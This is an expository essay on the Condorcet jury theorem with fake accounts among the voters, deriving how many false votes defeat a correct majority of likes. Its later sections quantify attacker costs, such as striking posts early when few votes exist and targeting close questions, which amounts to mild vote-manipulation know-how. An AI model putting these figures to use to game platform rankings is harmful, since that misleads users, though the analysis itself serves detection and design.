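# The Condorcet jury theorem when some of the voters are fake: how majorities fail and how jury selection can restore them

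## The jury theorem and the idea of a false vote

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns majority voting. Suppose a group must answer a yes-or-no question, and each member is right more often than wrong and judges independently of the others. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785. Few people remembered it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s. Today it is the standard formal argument for the "wisdom of crowds" and a common but much contested argument for democracy.

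Online platforms constantly hold something like Condorcet's vote. Users like or upvote posts, and the totals help decide which posts other people see. But some of the votes come from software, or from people with a purpose other than giving their honest opinion of the post. The theorem doesn't cover such votes, and the harm they do depends on which of its premises they break.

### Condorcet's setting and formula

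*Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem. There are exactly two alternatives, one of which is correct, and every voter votes for one of the two. All voters have the same competence *p*, which is the probability of voting for the correct alternative, and *p* is greater than 1/2. They vote independently, and the alternative with more votes wins.

The theorem requires conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, knowing how one voter voted gives no information about how another did. Votes can still be correlated when the answer is unknown. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) gives the example of two jurors in a trial. If the first votes guilty, that is some evidence that the defendant is guilty, which makes a guilty vote from the second more likely too, even if the jurors have never spoken. The theorem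 allows this correlation because it arises only from each vote's dependence on the truth.

With these premises, the probability that exactly *k* of *n* voters are right follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs tosses of a biased coin. Group correctness, the probability that the majority's answer is the correct one, is the sum over every possible correct majority. For an odd number of voters:

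$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which *k* voters are right, and the other two factors give the probability of each such pattern.

If each voter is right with probability *p* = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters (at least six) is right with probability about 0.75, and a majority of 101 voters with probability about 0.98. Larger groups do better because the voters' errors are scattered and partly cancel, while their slight lean towards the truth adds up.

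Majority voting magnifies whatever lean the voters have, so when *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the group less likely to be correct. At *p* = 0.4, the probability of a correct majority is 0.40 with one voter, about 0.25 with 11 and about 0.02 with 101. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the "dark side" of the theorem.

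Why one half is the dividing line becomes clear from what happens when two voters join a group of *n*, a step that *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses to prove the theorem. Two extra votes can change the result only if the first *n* votes split as narrowly as possible. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives

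$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which has the same sign as *p* − ½. For example, going from one voter to three at *p* = 0.6 adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the probability of a correct majority from 0.6 to 0.648.

### Two conclusions, one of them in dispute

The theorem makes two claims. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls them the growing-reliability thesis (larger groups are more likely to be right) and the infallibility thesis (the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows). Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, notes that the second was less original. It follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in 1785. As the group grows, the share of correct votes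 settles at *p*, so the majority is correct if *p* is above one half. Condorcet's new contribution was the growing-reliability thesis.

The infallibility thesis overstates how reliable large electorates are. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) consider voters who are each right with probability *p* = 0.51. A majority of 100,000 such voters would be correct with probability 0.99999999987. A country with millions of them would practically never err on a factual question with two possible answers, but no country has that record.

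They trace the fault to independence, which is usually questioned because voters talk to each other. They argue that it can fail even when voters don't. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from communicating. The economists still read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most competent economists will be wrong together. Shared theoretical assumptions have the same effect, and so does any shared circumstance that affects judgement, even weather that gives everybody a headache. Factors like these, which influence more than one vote, are called common causes. Adding economists to the panel doesn't correct the error, because they read the same misleading figures.

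Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of majority voting even when no voter is dishonest. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that classifies speakers at city council meetings from audio, using a majority vote among three versions of a classifier that all run on the same AI model. Individually, the versions were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, one point better than the best single version. Only 24 to 30 per cent of each version's errors were made by that version alone.

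One could try to rescue the theorem by holding fixed every common cause of the votes, including the evidence and the weather. Once these are fixed, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But then the competence premise fails. Suppose, as the handbook chapter does, that an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera. Jurors who are reliable across most trials will be wrong in this one, and enlarging the jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. So each premise is plausible, but the two are rarely plausible under the same description of the case.

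The claim that larger groups are more reliable can fail too. Dietrich and Spiekermann suppose that half of all questions are easy, with each voter right 99 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with each voter right 49 per cent of the time. The average voter scores 74 per cent. A very large group gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, worse than a single voter.

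They repair this by assuming that competence is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. Larger groups then still perform better, but their accuracy approaches the share of easy questions plus half the share of questions on which voters are only as accurate as a coin flip. If 80 per cent of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.8 as more voters join.

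Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitably chosen voting rule still converges on the correct answer despite considerable correlation, provided that the average covariance between voters (roughly, how far their votes move together) becomes small as the population grows. The two results are compatible because the average covariance can become small when people influence mainly their neighbours, but not when the whole population has read the same false report. The second case seems too common in large online audiences for anyone to rely on their infallibility, even without fake accounts.

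### Reading a like as a vote

*Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard, 2023) applies the theorem to reactions, treating an upvote as a vote that a post is of high quality and a downvote as a vote that it is not. Summed reactions could then help users find the posts worth their attention. *Linking as voting* (Masterton, Olsson and Angere, 2016) earlier applied the same idea to web search. It treats a link to a webpage as a vote for that page, and proves that ranking by links tracks importance as the number of pages grows, provided that those who place the links act independently and have a minimum of competence.

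This reading assumes above all that there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that whatever makes an answer correct must not depend on who votes or how the votes are counted. Whether a post reports the figures accurately meets this condition, but whether a joke is funny may not, since a judgement of taste may only express a liking. If "high quality" only means "what most people like", the majority is right by definition and the theorem adds nothing. Black, who brought the theorem back to notice, rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections.

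Whether the jury theorem applies depends on what question the voters think they are answering. In the handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann compare ways of asking about Britain's membership of the European Union. Whether voters "prefer" to remain is a question about their wishes, whereas whether membership is "better for the UK" calls for a judgement that could be mistaken. A like button comes with no question, and some people press it because a post is accurate, others to greet a friend. The theorem applies to likes only to the extent that users use the button to judge quality, whether on their own or because the platform gets them to.

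Another difficulty is that Condorcet's voters all vote, while most people who see a post do not, and many platforms offer no downvote. Masterton and colleagues raise the same doubt about the web, where a missing link could be a vote against a page or an abstention. Jahn and colleagues avoid the problem by studying a simplified case in which every user votes up or down on every post. They also give their simulated honest users a competence between 0.65 and 0.95, at which 25 users are enough for the majority to be almost perfectly accurate. They chose that range partly to make the majority converge quickly, so the result is not evidence of how competent real users are.

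Voters must also be competent at judging both good and bad posts. A user who upvotes nearly everything will be right about almost all the good posts and wrong about almost all the bad ones. If most posts are good, that user will be right most of the time, but the upvotes will carry hardly any information.

### Authentic voters and false votes

Condorcet's framework also assumes, without saying so, that people vote sincerely. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out this premise but set it aside, and most of the literature that does pursue it concerns voters who all want the group to be right. For instance, a juror may reason that her vote matters only if the other eight are evenly split, that an even split is itself evidence of innocence, and that she should therefore vote against her first impression. She is still trying to help the jury, whereas the fake accounts considered here are not.

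An authentic voter votes for what he or she believes to be the correct answer. An inauthentic account, whether run by software or a person, is one whose votes serve some aim other than giving its holder's honest judgement. A false vote is a vote cast inauthentically. Whether a vote is false depends on its purpose, so a paid account that upvotes an excellent article has cast a false vote, while an honest user who falls for a hoax and upvotes it has not. Not every vote from an inauthentic account is false, since several of the account types that Jahn and colleagues simulate vote honestly most of the time as cover. Their simulation also includes "lone wolves", ordinary individuals who upvote a poor post out of sympathy or downvote a good one out of spite. Those votes are also false under this definition.

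False votes come in four kinds, according to what decides them:

- random votes, which a coin toss might as well have produced;
- votes that are always wrong;
- votes that always go to one side, such as an upvote for every post;
- votes cast on a shared cue, such as a post's author, its political viewpoint or a tag from whoever controls the accounts.

How often each kind of voter is right depends partly on the base rate, the fraction of posts that are good. The table below uses figures from the simulation by Jahn and colleagues, in which 75 per cent of posts are good and an honest voter is right 80 per cent of the time on average. The account in the last row upvotes every post that has the cue and votes honestly on the rest. The cue appears on half of all posts, regardless of their quality.

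| Account | Right on good posts | Right on bad posts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest voter | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always upvotes | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Upvotes on a shared cue | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |

Random votes are the mildest of these. They favour neither answer, so they dilute the honest majority's lead without pushing against it.

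An account that is always wrong is the worst case for any single vote, but it is probably rare, because whoever runs it has to know the right answer every time. For example, a saboteur with a competence of 0.8 who always votes against their own judgement will still vote correctly one time in five. A controller who wants the account to be wrong also has no reason to correct it, so Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument that systematically wrong voters can become competent by reversing their judgements once they notice the problem does not apply.

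One-sided votes are harder to recognise because the account in the table is right on three posts out of four, even though nobody looked at any of them. All its errors are on bad posts, which a quality vote is meant to catch. Models of opinion often include voters of this type. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), a few "zealots" never change their vote whatever the others do, and some of them are on the correct side.

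Accounts that vote together on a shared instruction or cue form a bloc, and their votes break the premise of conditional independence. Random, always-wrong and one-sided votes all fall short on competence, but they can satisfy conditional independence: for someone who knows the right answer and the kind of account, one such vote doesn't help predict the next. In a bloc, if one member upvotes a bad post, the cue is probably present, and the rest are probably upvoting it too. Taken individually, each member's record is only two and a half points below the honest average.

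## How many false votes defeat a correct majority

A fake account whose vote is conditionally independent of the others can harm a majority only through its low chance of being correct. The same formula therefore gives the share of fake accounts at which honest voters start to lose, whether the fake votes are random, always wrong or one-sided. Accounts that vote as a bloc are not independent, so the formula can't determine how much damage they do.

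### The threshold

Let *f* be the infiltration share, *p* the competence of the authentic voters and *q* the competence of the inauthentic accounts. A vote picked at random from all those cast comes from an authentic voter with probability 1 − *f*, and is then right with probability *p*. With probability *f* it comes from an inauthentic account, and is then right with probability *q*. The mean competence of the whole electorate is therefore

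$$m=(1-f)\,p+f\,q$$

In a large electorate the share of correct votes settles close to *m*. The majority is then almost certainly right if *m* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Setting *m* equal to one half gives *p* − *f*(*p* − *q*) = ½, and solving for *f* gives the threshold:

$$f^{*}=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{p-q}$$

The numerator is the authentic voters' advantage over a coin toss, and the denominator is the competence lost each time a false vote replaces an authentic one. The formula applies when *p* is above one half and *q* is below it. If *q* is one half or more, no infiltration share below 100 per cent lowers the mean to one half.

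For accounts that are always wrong, *q* is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(2*p*). The same result follows from counting votes. Of 100 authentic voters with a competence of 0.8, about 80 will be right and 20 wrong, a lead of 60. Each always-wrong account reduces this lead by one vote.

| Competence of authentic voters | Threshold share of all votes | Always-wrong accounts per 100 authentic voters |
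|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 40 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 80 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 100 |

The honest users that Jahn and colleagues simulated, whose average competence is 0.8, can thus outvote a fairly large share of false votes. A crowd whose members are right 55 per cent of the time loses its correct majority once one vote in eleven is false. These figures assume that the false votes don't change the authentic ones, which is doubtful wherever people can see the running total before they vote.

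### Why the mean is enough

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, which isn't true of an infiltrated electorate. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extends the result to independent voters with any mixture of competences, using their mean competence. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 if mean competence stays at least some fixed amount above one half, and approaches 0 if it stays at least some fixed amount below. The statistician Philip Boland published a closely related result in the same year.

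Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give a short proof based on an inequality by Wassily Hoeffding, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With *N* votes in total, the expected number of correct ones is *Nm*, which exceeds half of the votes by *N*(*m* − ½). The majority can fail only if the actual number falls short of the expected one by at least that much. In its usual form, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

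$$\Pr(\text{majority fails})\le e^{-2N\left(m-\frac12\right)^{2}}$$

With 1,000 votes and a mean competence of 0.55, the right-hand side is about 0.007. The argument does not depend on how competence is spread among the voters. The mean may even approach one half as the electorate grows, as long as its excess over one half shrinks more slowly than 1/√*N*. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the theorem to hold when votes are independent.

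The theorem is about large groups, and in small ones mean competence can be a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with a competence of 0.8 and two who are always wrong. Their mean competence is 0.48, but the majority is right 51.2 per cent of the time, because it is right whenever all three able voters are. Conversely, one infallible voter and two with a competence of 0.28 have a mean competence of 0.52, but their majority is right only 48.2 per cent of the time.

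If voters' mean probability of being right is exactly one half, the probability that the majority is right can be anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, even in very large groups. The upper figure arises in a group much like an infiltrated crowd. Suppose 50 fake accounts always vote wrong, and 51 authentic voters are each right with probability 101/102. The majority is right only if all 51 are, which has a probability of about 0.605.

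*A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Kanazawa, 1998) derives a guarantee for finite groups from Hoeffding's work. If mean competence is at least ½ + 1/(2*N*), which is 0.505 for 100 voters, a group of unequal voters does at least as well as a group of the same size whose members all have the mean competence. Arrhenius and Markström point out that this is not a reason to welcome weak voters. With the mean held fixed, every weak member has to be offset by stronger ones, and the strong members produce the benefit. For instance, three voters with a competence of 0.7 are right 78.4 per cent of the time, while a group with competences of 1, 1 and 0.1 has the same mean and is always right, because its first two members are always right and form a majority.

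Adding weak voters to an existing group lowers its mean competence. Braha and de Aguiar note in their review of the literature that this loss can at first outweigh the benefit of having more voters. Three voters with a competence of 0.9 reach a correct majority 97.2 per cent of the time. If two voters with a competence of 0.55 join them, the figure falls to 93.1 per cent, although both newcomers are better than a coin toss. The mean therefore shows which side of the threshold a large electorate is on, but not how accurate a particular group is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) recommends computing a panel's accuracy from the full list of its members' competences when that list is available.

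### Random votes

Random votes have a competence of one half, so they can never pull the mean below one half. They do reduce its margin above one half, from *p* − ½ to (1 − *f*)(*p* − ½). Hoeffding's bound depends on the number of votes times the square of this margin, so keeping the same bound takes about 1/(1 − *f*)² times as many votes in total. If half of all votes are random, that is four times as many votes, including twice as many authentic ones. If nine in ten are random, it is a hundred times as many, including ten times as many authentic ones.

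*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) found the same relation in paid online work, where some people label images or text carefully and others click at random to collect the fee. In the simplest version of their model, the careful workers are always right, and the number of votes a majority needs grows with one over the square of their share.

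Even a tiny share of good voters can be enough to make the majority reliable. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everybody else votes at random. The majority becomes reliable if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the size of the crowd, and is no better than a coin toss if it grows more slowly. This is because the random votes mostly cancel, leaving a surplus on one side that is typically about the square root of their number. In a crowd of a million that surplus is about 1,000 votes, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time with 1,000 experts and more than 99 per cent of the time with 3,000.

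Bounds like Hoeffding's can make random votes look more harmful than they are. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) applies such a bound to 20 labellers, ten who always answer truthfully and ten who answer at random, and gets an upper limit of 8 per cent on the majority's error rate. The true rate is far lower, because the truthful votes fail to win only if all ten random votes are wrong. This happens once in 1,024 cases, and even then the result is a tie.

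But this tolerance depends on the votes being truly random. In the crowd of a million with 1,000 experts, suppose that the other 999,000 voters are right 49.9 per cent of the time instead of 50. They produce an expected surplus of about 2,000 wrong votes, twice what the experts can offset. A large enough group of fake accounts that vote almost at random as camouflage can therefore outvote the experts with only a very slight bias towards the wrong answer.

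### Always-wrong votes and saboteurs

The threshold formula applies to always-wrong accounts without adjustment, because they satisfy conditional independence even though they agree with each other on every question.

Saboteurs who are only as well informed as honest voters and vote against their own judgement have a competence of 1 − *p*. Putting this into the formula gives a threshold of one half, whatever the value of *p*. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) reached the same figure in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* for networks of sensors that send yes-or-no reports, some of them falsified, to a central unit.

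Their result covers more than majority voting. When half of the sensors reverse every reading, any set of reports is as likely under one answer as under the other, so no method of combining them can recover the truth. When more than half are compromised, reversing every reading is no longer the best attack, because a central unit that knew of it could reverse the result. At 80 per cent, the attackers do better by reversing about five readings in eight, which again leaves the reports with no information. A plain majority vote does not correct for reversal, so reversing every reading remains the stronger attack against it.

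*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) likewise says that reliable decisions remain possible as long as fewer than half the sensors falsify their reports. That limit holds only if the attackers know nothing beyond their own readings. Attackers who know the truth need only 37.5 per cent of the votes to defeat honest voters with a competence of 0.8. Kailkhura and colleagues regard the assumption that attackers know the truth as unrealistic for sensors, though useful as a worst case. It is more realistic for bought votes, since a person who pays for upvotes on a worthless post often knows that the post is worthless.

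### One-sided votes

For accounts that upvote everything, average competence is the wrong figure to put into the formula. When 75 per cent of posts are good, these accounts have an average competence *q* of 0.75, which suggests that no number of them could defeat the majority.

The calculation has to treat good and bad posts separately. Suppose that three quarters of posts are good, 40 per cent of votes are automatic upvotes, and authentic voters have a competence of 0.8 on both kinds of post. Mean competence is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88 on good posts, higher than without the false votes, but only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on bad posts. With many voters, the majority will therefore approve nearly all the bad posts. Group correctness falls from almost 100 per cent to 75 per cent, and every error is a bad post that was approved. Mean competence over all posts is 0.78, which is too high to show the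 failure on bad posts.

One-sided accounts therefore do harm only on questions where their vote is wrong, and there they do exactly as much harm as always-wrong accounts. The relevant *p* is the authentic voters' competence on those questions alone. If users recognise only 60 per cent of bad posts as bad, the threshold drops to 16.7 per cent, however good they are at recognising good ones.

The always-wrong threshold is relevant even though hardly any account is wrong about everything. A campaign to promote one bad post only needs accounts that vote wrongly on that post, and it can get those votes by instructing the accounts to upvote it.

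### From shares to numbers of accounts

For a vote of limited size, the useful quantity is the authentic margin, the number of correct authentic votes minus the number of incorrect ones. Each of the *n* authentic voters adds 1 to it with probability *p* and subtracts 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The margin therefore has

$$\text{mean}=n(2p-1),\qquad \text{standard deviation}=2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation measures how far the margin typically is from its mean. Always-wrong accounts don't change the standard deviation, because *b* of them always subtract exactly *b* from the margin. The majority is right if the authentic margin is greater than *b*.

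If 100 authentic voters each vote correctly with probability 0.8, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Adding 40 fake accounts that always vote wrong reduces the average lead to 20 votes, or 2.5 standard deviations. With 60 fake accounts the average margin is zero, and with 80 the correct side trails by an average of 2.5 standard deviations. The exact binomial probabilities are as follows.

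| Always-wrong accounts | Share of all votes | Majority right | Tie | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28.6% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 46.0% | 9.9% | 44.1% |
| 80 | 44.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.4% |

With 40 false accounts the majority is nearly always right, but with 80 it is nearly always wrong. Adding 1,000 accounts that vote at random to the same 100 voters would still leave the majority right about 97 per cent of the time.

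The first row also illustrates Kanazawa's guarantee. The 140 voters have a mean competence of 0.571. If they all had exactly that competence, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time, less often than the majority of the actual mixture. Below the threshold, the mixture does worse than equal voters with the same mean. In the last row, where the mean is 0.444, equal voters would have about a 6 per cent chance of being right, and the mixture has almost none.

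The threshold is sharper when there are more authentic voters, because their mean margin grows in proportion to their number, *n*, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*. With 10,000 authentic voters of the same competence, the mean margin is 6,000 and the standard deviation is 80. The outcome goes from 99 per cent likely to be right to 99 per cent likely to be wrong as the number of false votes rises from about 5,800 to 6,200, or from 36.7 to 38.3 per cent of all votes. With 100 authentic voters, the same change requires the false share to rise from 29 to 44 per cent.

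An attacker's cost depends on the number of fake accounts, rather than their share of the vote. Cancelling the expected margin of *n* authentic voters with competence *p* takes *n*(2*p* − 1) accounts that always vote wrong. For 1,000 authentic voters, that is 600 accounts at a competence of 0.8, 100 at 0.55 and only 20 at 0.51. Close questions take fewer accounts because the authentic votes already nearly cancel out. At 0.51, the majority is right only about 74 per cent of the time even without interference, because the mean margin of 20 votes is smaller than its standard deviation of 32.

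Posts with few votes are easy to attack because the correct majority's margin is small. Ten authentic votes at a competence of 0.8 have an expected margin of six, so an attacker can match it with a handful of accounts and reuse them on the next post. Every post also has few votes just after it appears, so an attacker who acts then needs few accounts to control the total. The effect lasts only if the early total influences later votes or the number of people who see the post.

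An attacker needs even fewer accounts when taking over existing votes instead of adding new ones. Adding a wrong vote shifts the margin by one, whereas changing a correct vote to a wrong one shifts it by two. An attacker would have to replace about 38 randomly chosen voters out of 100 with a competence of 0.8 to defeat the correct majority. If the attacker could wait until the votes stood at 80 to 20 and then change only correct ones, changing 31 would be enough.

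A different way of counting would not remove this weakness. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) proves that majority voting is the most resistant of all balanced rules for two options, meaning rules under which each option wins in half of the possible combinations of votes. If an adversary can change a given number of votes after they are cast, the adversary can alter the outcome in the fewest combinations under majority voting. A rule that follows a single voter is also balanced, but changing that voter's vote always changes the outcome. The proof counts every combination equally, so it doesn't rule out better protection when there is evidence about which accounts are false.

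### Are honest crowds usually above one half?

All of these thresholds depend on the honest voters having a competence above one half. A common argument is that this is nearly guaranteed, because people have some evidence, evidence tends to point towards the truth, and anyone who did worse than a coin toss could improve by reversing their answers.

*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) examines how likely the theorem's conclusion is to hold when we don't know how competent the voters are. It treats each voter's competence as a random draw from some distribution. If that distribution is centred on one half, as when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is zero probability that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the crowd grows.

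The proof uses Berend and Paroush's condition, which in the ordinary case requires this ratio to grow without limit:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-\frac n2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

The numerator is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of correct votes. When competences are independent draws centred on one half, the positive and negative deviations nearly cancel. The numerator then grows only as fast as the denominator, so the ratio keeps fluctuating over about the same range as the crowd grows. If each competence is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, about half of all large crowds have between a 32 and a 68 per cent chance of being right, and adding voters does not narrow that range.

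If the distribution's mean is even slightly above one half, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability 1, but if it is even slightly below, large majorities are almost certain to be wrong. Romaniega Sancho calls the theorem a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

I don't think the zero is evidence that honest crowds are incompetent, because it follows from assuming a distribution centred exactly on one half.

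The result also depends on drawing each voter's competence separately. Voters who face the same question share its difficulty, so their competences are likely to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where all voters have the same competence and every value is equally likely, Romaniega Sancho calculates that the theorem holds with probability one half. The analysis still establishes that the theorem assumes voters lean towards the truth and doesn't prove it, so somebody has to show this separately.

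A small lean towards the correct answer gives little protection against false votes. With a mean competence of 0.51, a large honest crowd is almost certain to be right. But if just over 2 per cent of all votes come from accounts that always vote wrong, the mean falls below one half and, by the same mathematics, the crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

Even honest voters who are incompetent probably wouldn't reverse their answers. Romaniega Sancho argues that they would have to know they were worse than a coin toss and then be willing to vote against their own opinion. Experiments on how well people judge their own knowledge usually find overconfidence, which makes it unlikely that these voters would know how unreliable they are.

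Karger and colleagues suggest another way to secure the premise, by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. Voters are then right more often than not by definition. But if the crowd includes fake accounts, their answers help determine what counts as correct.

The votes themselves cannot settle the matter either. Goodin and Estlund observe in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that a 60 to 40 result in a large vote implies an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40, depending on which side is right. False votes remove even that information. If 20 of the 60 upvotes were bought, the authentic voters split 40 to 40. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start with all possible competences equally likely and use the jury's vote to update those probabilities. This is a sensible way to handle unknown competence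 among honest jurors, but applying it to likes would also require an estimate of the infiltration share.

In practice, the damage from false votes depends on how competence varies from one question to the next. If a share *f* of votes is always wrong, the threshold formula implies that the majority is right only on questions where authentic competence exceeds 1/(2(1 − *f*)). That threshold is 0.526 when 5 per cent of votes are false, 0.556 at 10 per cent and 0.625 at 20 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that authentic competence is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9 across questions. A large honest crowd would then be right on 80 per cent of them. With 10 per cent of votes always wrong, it would be right on 69 per cent, and with 20 per cent, on 55 per cent. An attacker who can choose where to vote would do more damage with the same number of accounts by skipping the questions that the crowd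 already gets wrong and those where its correct majority is too large to overturn.

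## What coordination among accounts does to a majority

Accounts that vote as a bloc can make a majority much less accurate even if each of them is right as often as an honest voter and mean competence therefore doesn't fall.

A majority of 101 authentic voters, each with a competence of 0.6, is right about 98 per cent of the time. An operator then adds 30 accounts that all copy the operator's judgement, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, so every voter in the enlarged group of 131 still has a competence of 0.6. The majority is now right only about 66 per cent of the time, whereas it would be right about 99 per cent of the time if the new accounts judged independently.

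### The bloc right and the bloc wrong

This figure comes from treating the operator's right and wrong judgements as separate cases. In each case the bloc's vote is fixed and only the authentic votes are uncertain. Those votes are independent, so the binomial formula applies to them. On average 60.6 of the 101 authentic voters are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and a majority of the 131 votes is 66.

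- If the bloc is right, it supplies 30 correct votes and the authentic voters need to supply only 36. That is five standard deviations below their average, so the majority is practically certain to be right.
- If the bloc is wrong, all 66 correct votes must come from authentic voters. The probability of that is about 0.16.

Weighting each case by its probability gives

$$0.6\times 1.00+0.4\times 0.16\approx 0.66$$

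The same calculation for other sizes of bloc shows how quickly the damage grows.

| Accounts in the bloc | Share of all votes | Majority right if bloc is right | Majority right if bloc is wrong | Group correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | 98% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 100% | 51% | 80% |
| 30 | 22.9% | 100% | 16% | 66% |
| 40 | 28.4% | 100% | 2% | 61% |

When the bloc is wrong, the threshold for always-wrong accounts applies, which is 16.7 per cent of all votes at a competence of 0.6. In a very large crowd, a bloc below that share hardly matters. A bloc above it makes the majority agree with the operator on almost every question, so the group is right only as often as the operator. With 101,000 authentic voters and 30,000 copies, for example, that would be 60 per cent of the time.

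A well-informed operator can also make the majority less accurate, even when each added account is right much more often than the individual voters it joins. If the 30 copied votes were right 90 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the authentic voters alone.

Splitting the bloc reduces the harm. If three operators each ran ten accounts and judged independently, again with a competence of 0.6, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time, because all three would seldom be wrong at once. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a single source of influence as the worst case.

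### Correlation and the effective number of voters

The usual measure of dependence between two voters is the correlation of their correctness. For two voters of competence *p*, it is

$$r=\frac{\Pr(\text{both right})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation between two voters is 0 if they are right independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the group of 131, any two members of the bloc have a correlation of 1, and every other pair has a correlation of 0. The bloc's 30 members form 435 of the group's 8,515 pairs, so the average correlation is about 0.05.

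That sounds negligible, but correlation adds up over pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the jury theorem to teams of language models, gives the variance of the number of correct votes as *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Without correlation, it would be *np*(1 − *p*). The share of correct votes therefore varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent voters:

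$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At *r* = 0.05, 11 voters are equivalent to 7.3 independent ones, 101 voters to 16.8, and 1,001 voters to 19.6. The effective number never reaches 1/*r*, which is 20, however many voters join.

The effective size describes only the variance of the vote, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The group of 131 has an effective size of about 17. A majority of 17 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 is right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority of the infiltrated group is right 66 per cent of the time. The two votes have the same variance, but they are distributed differently. The share of correct votes among independent voters clusters around 60 per cent, whereas in the infiltrated group it is about 69 per cent when the bloc is right and 46 per cent when the bloc is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives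 a formula for majority correctness that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of votes, and presents it as an approximation.

Braha and de Aguiar credit the economist Serguei Kaniovski with the general point that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in majority accuracy. For example, two large crowds can each have a mean competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of voters. In the first, voters have a competence of 0.70 on 55 per cent of questions and 0.48 on the rest. In the second, they have a competence of 0.75 on 35 per cent of questions and 0.52 on the rest. The first crowd's majority is right only about 55 per cent of the time, because it is usually wrong on the questions where competence falls below one half. The second crowd's competence is always above one half, so its majority is almost always right.

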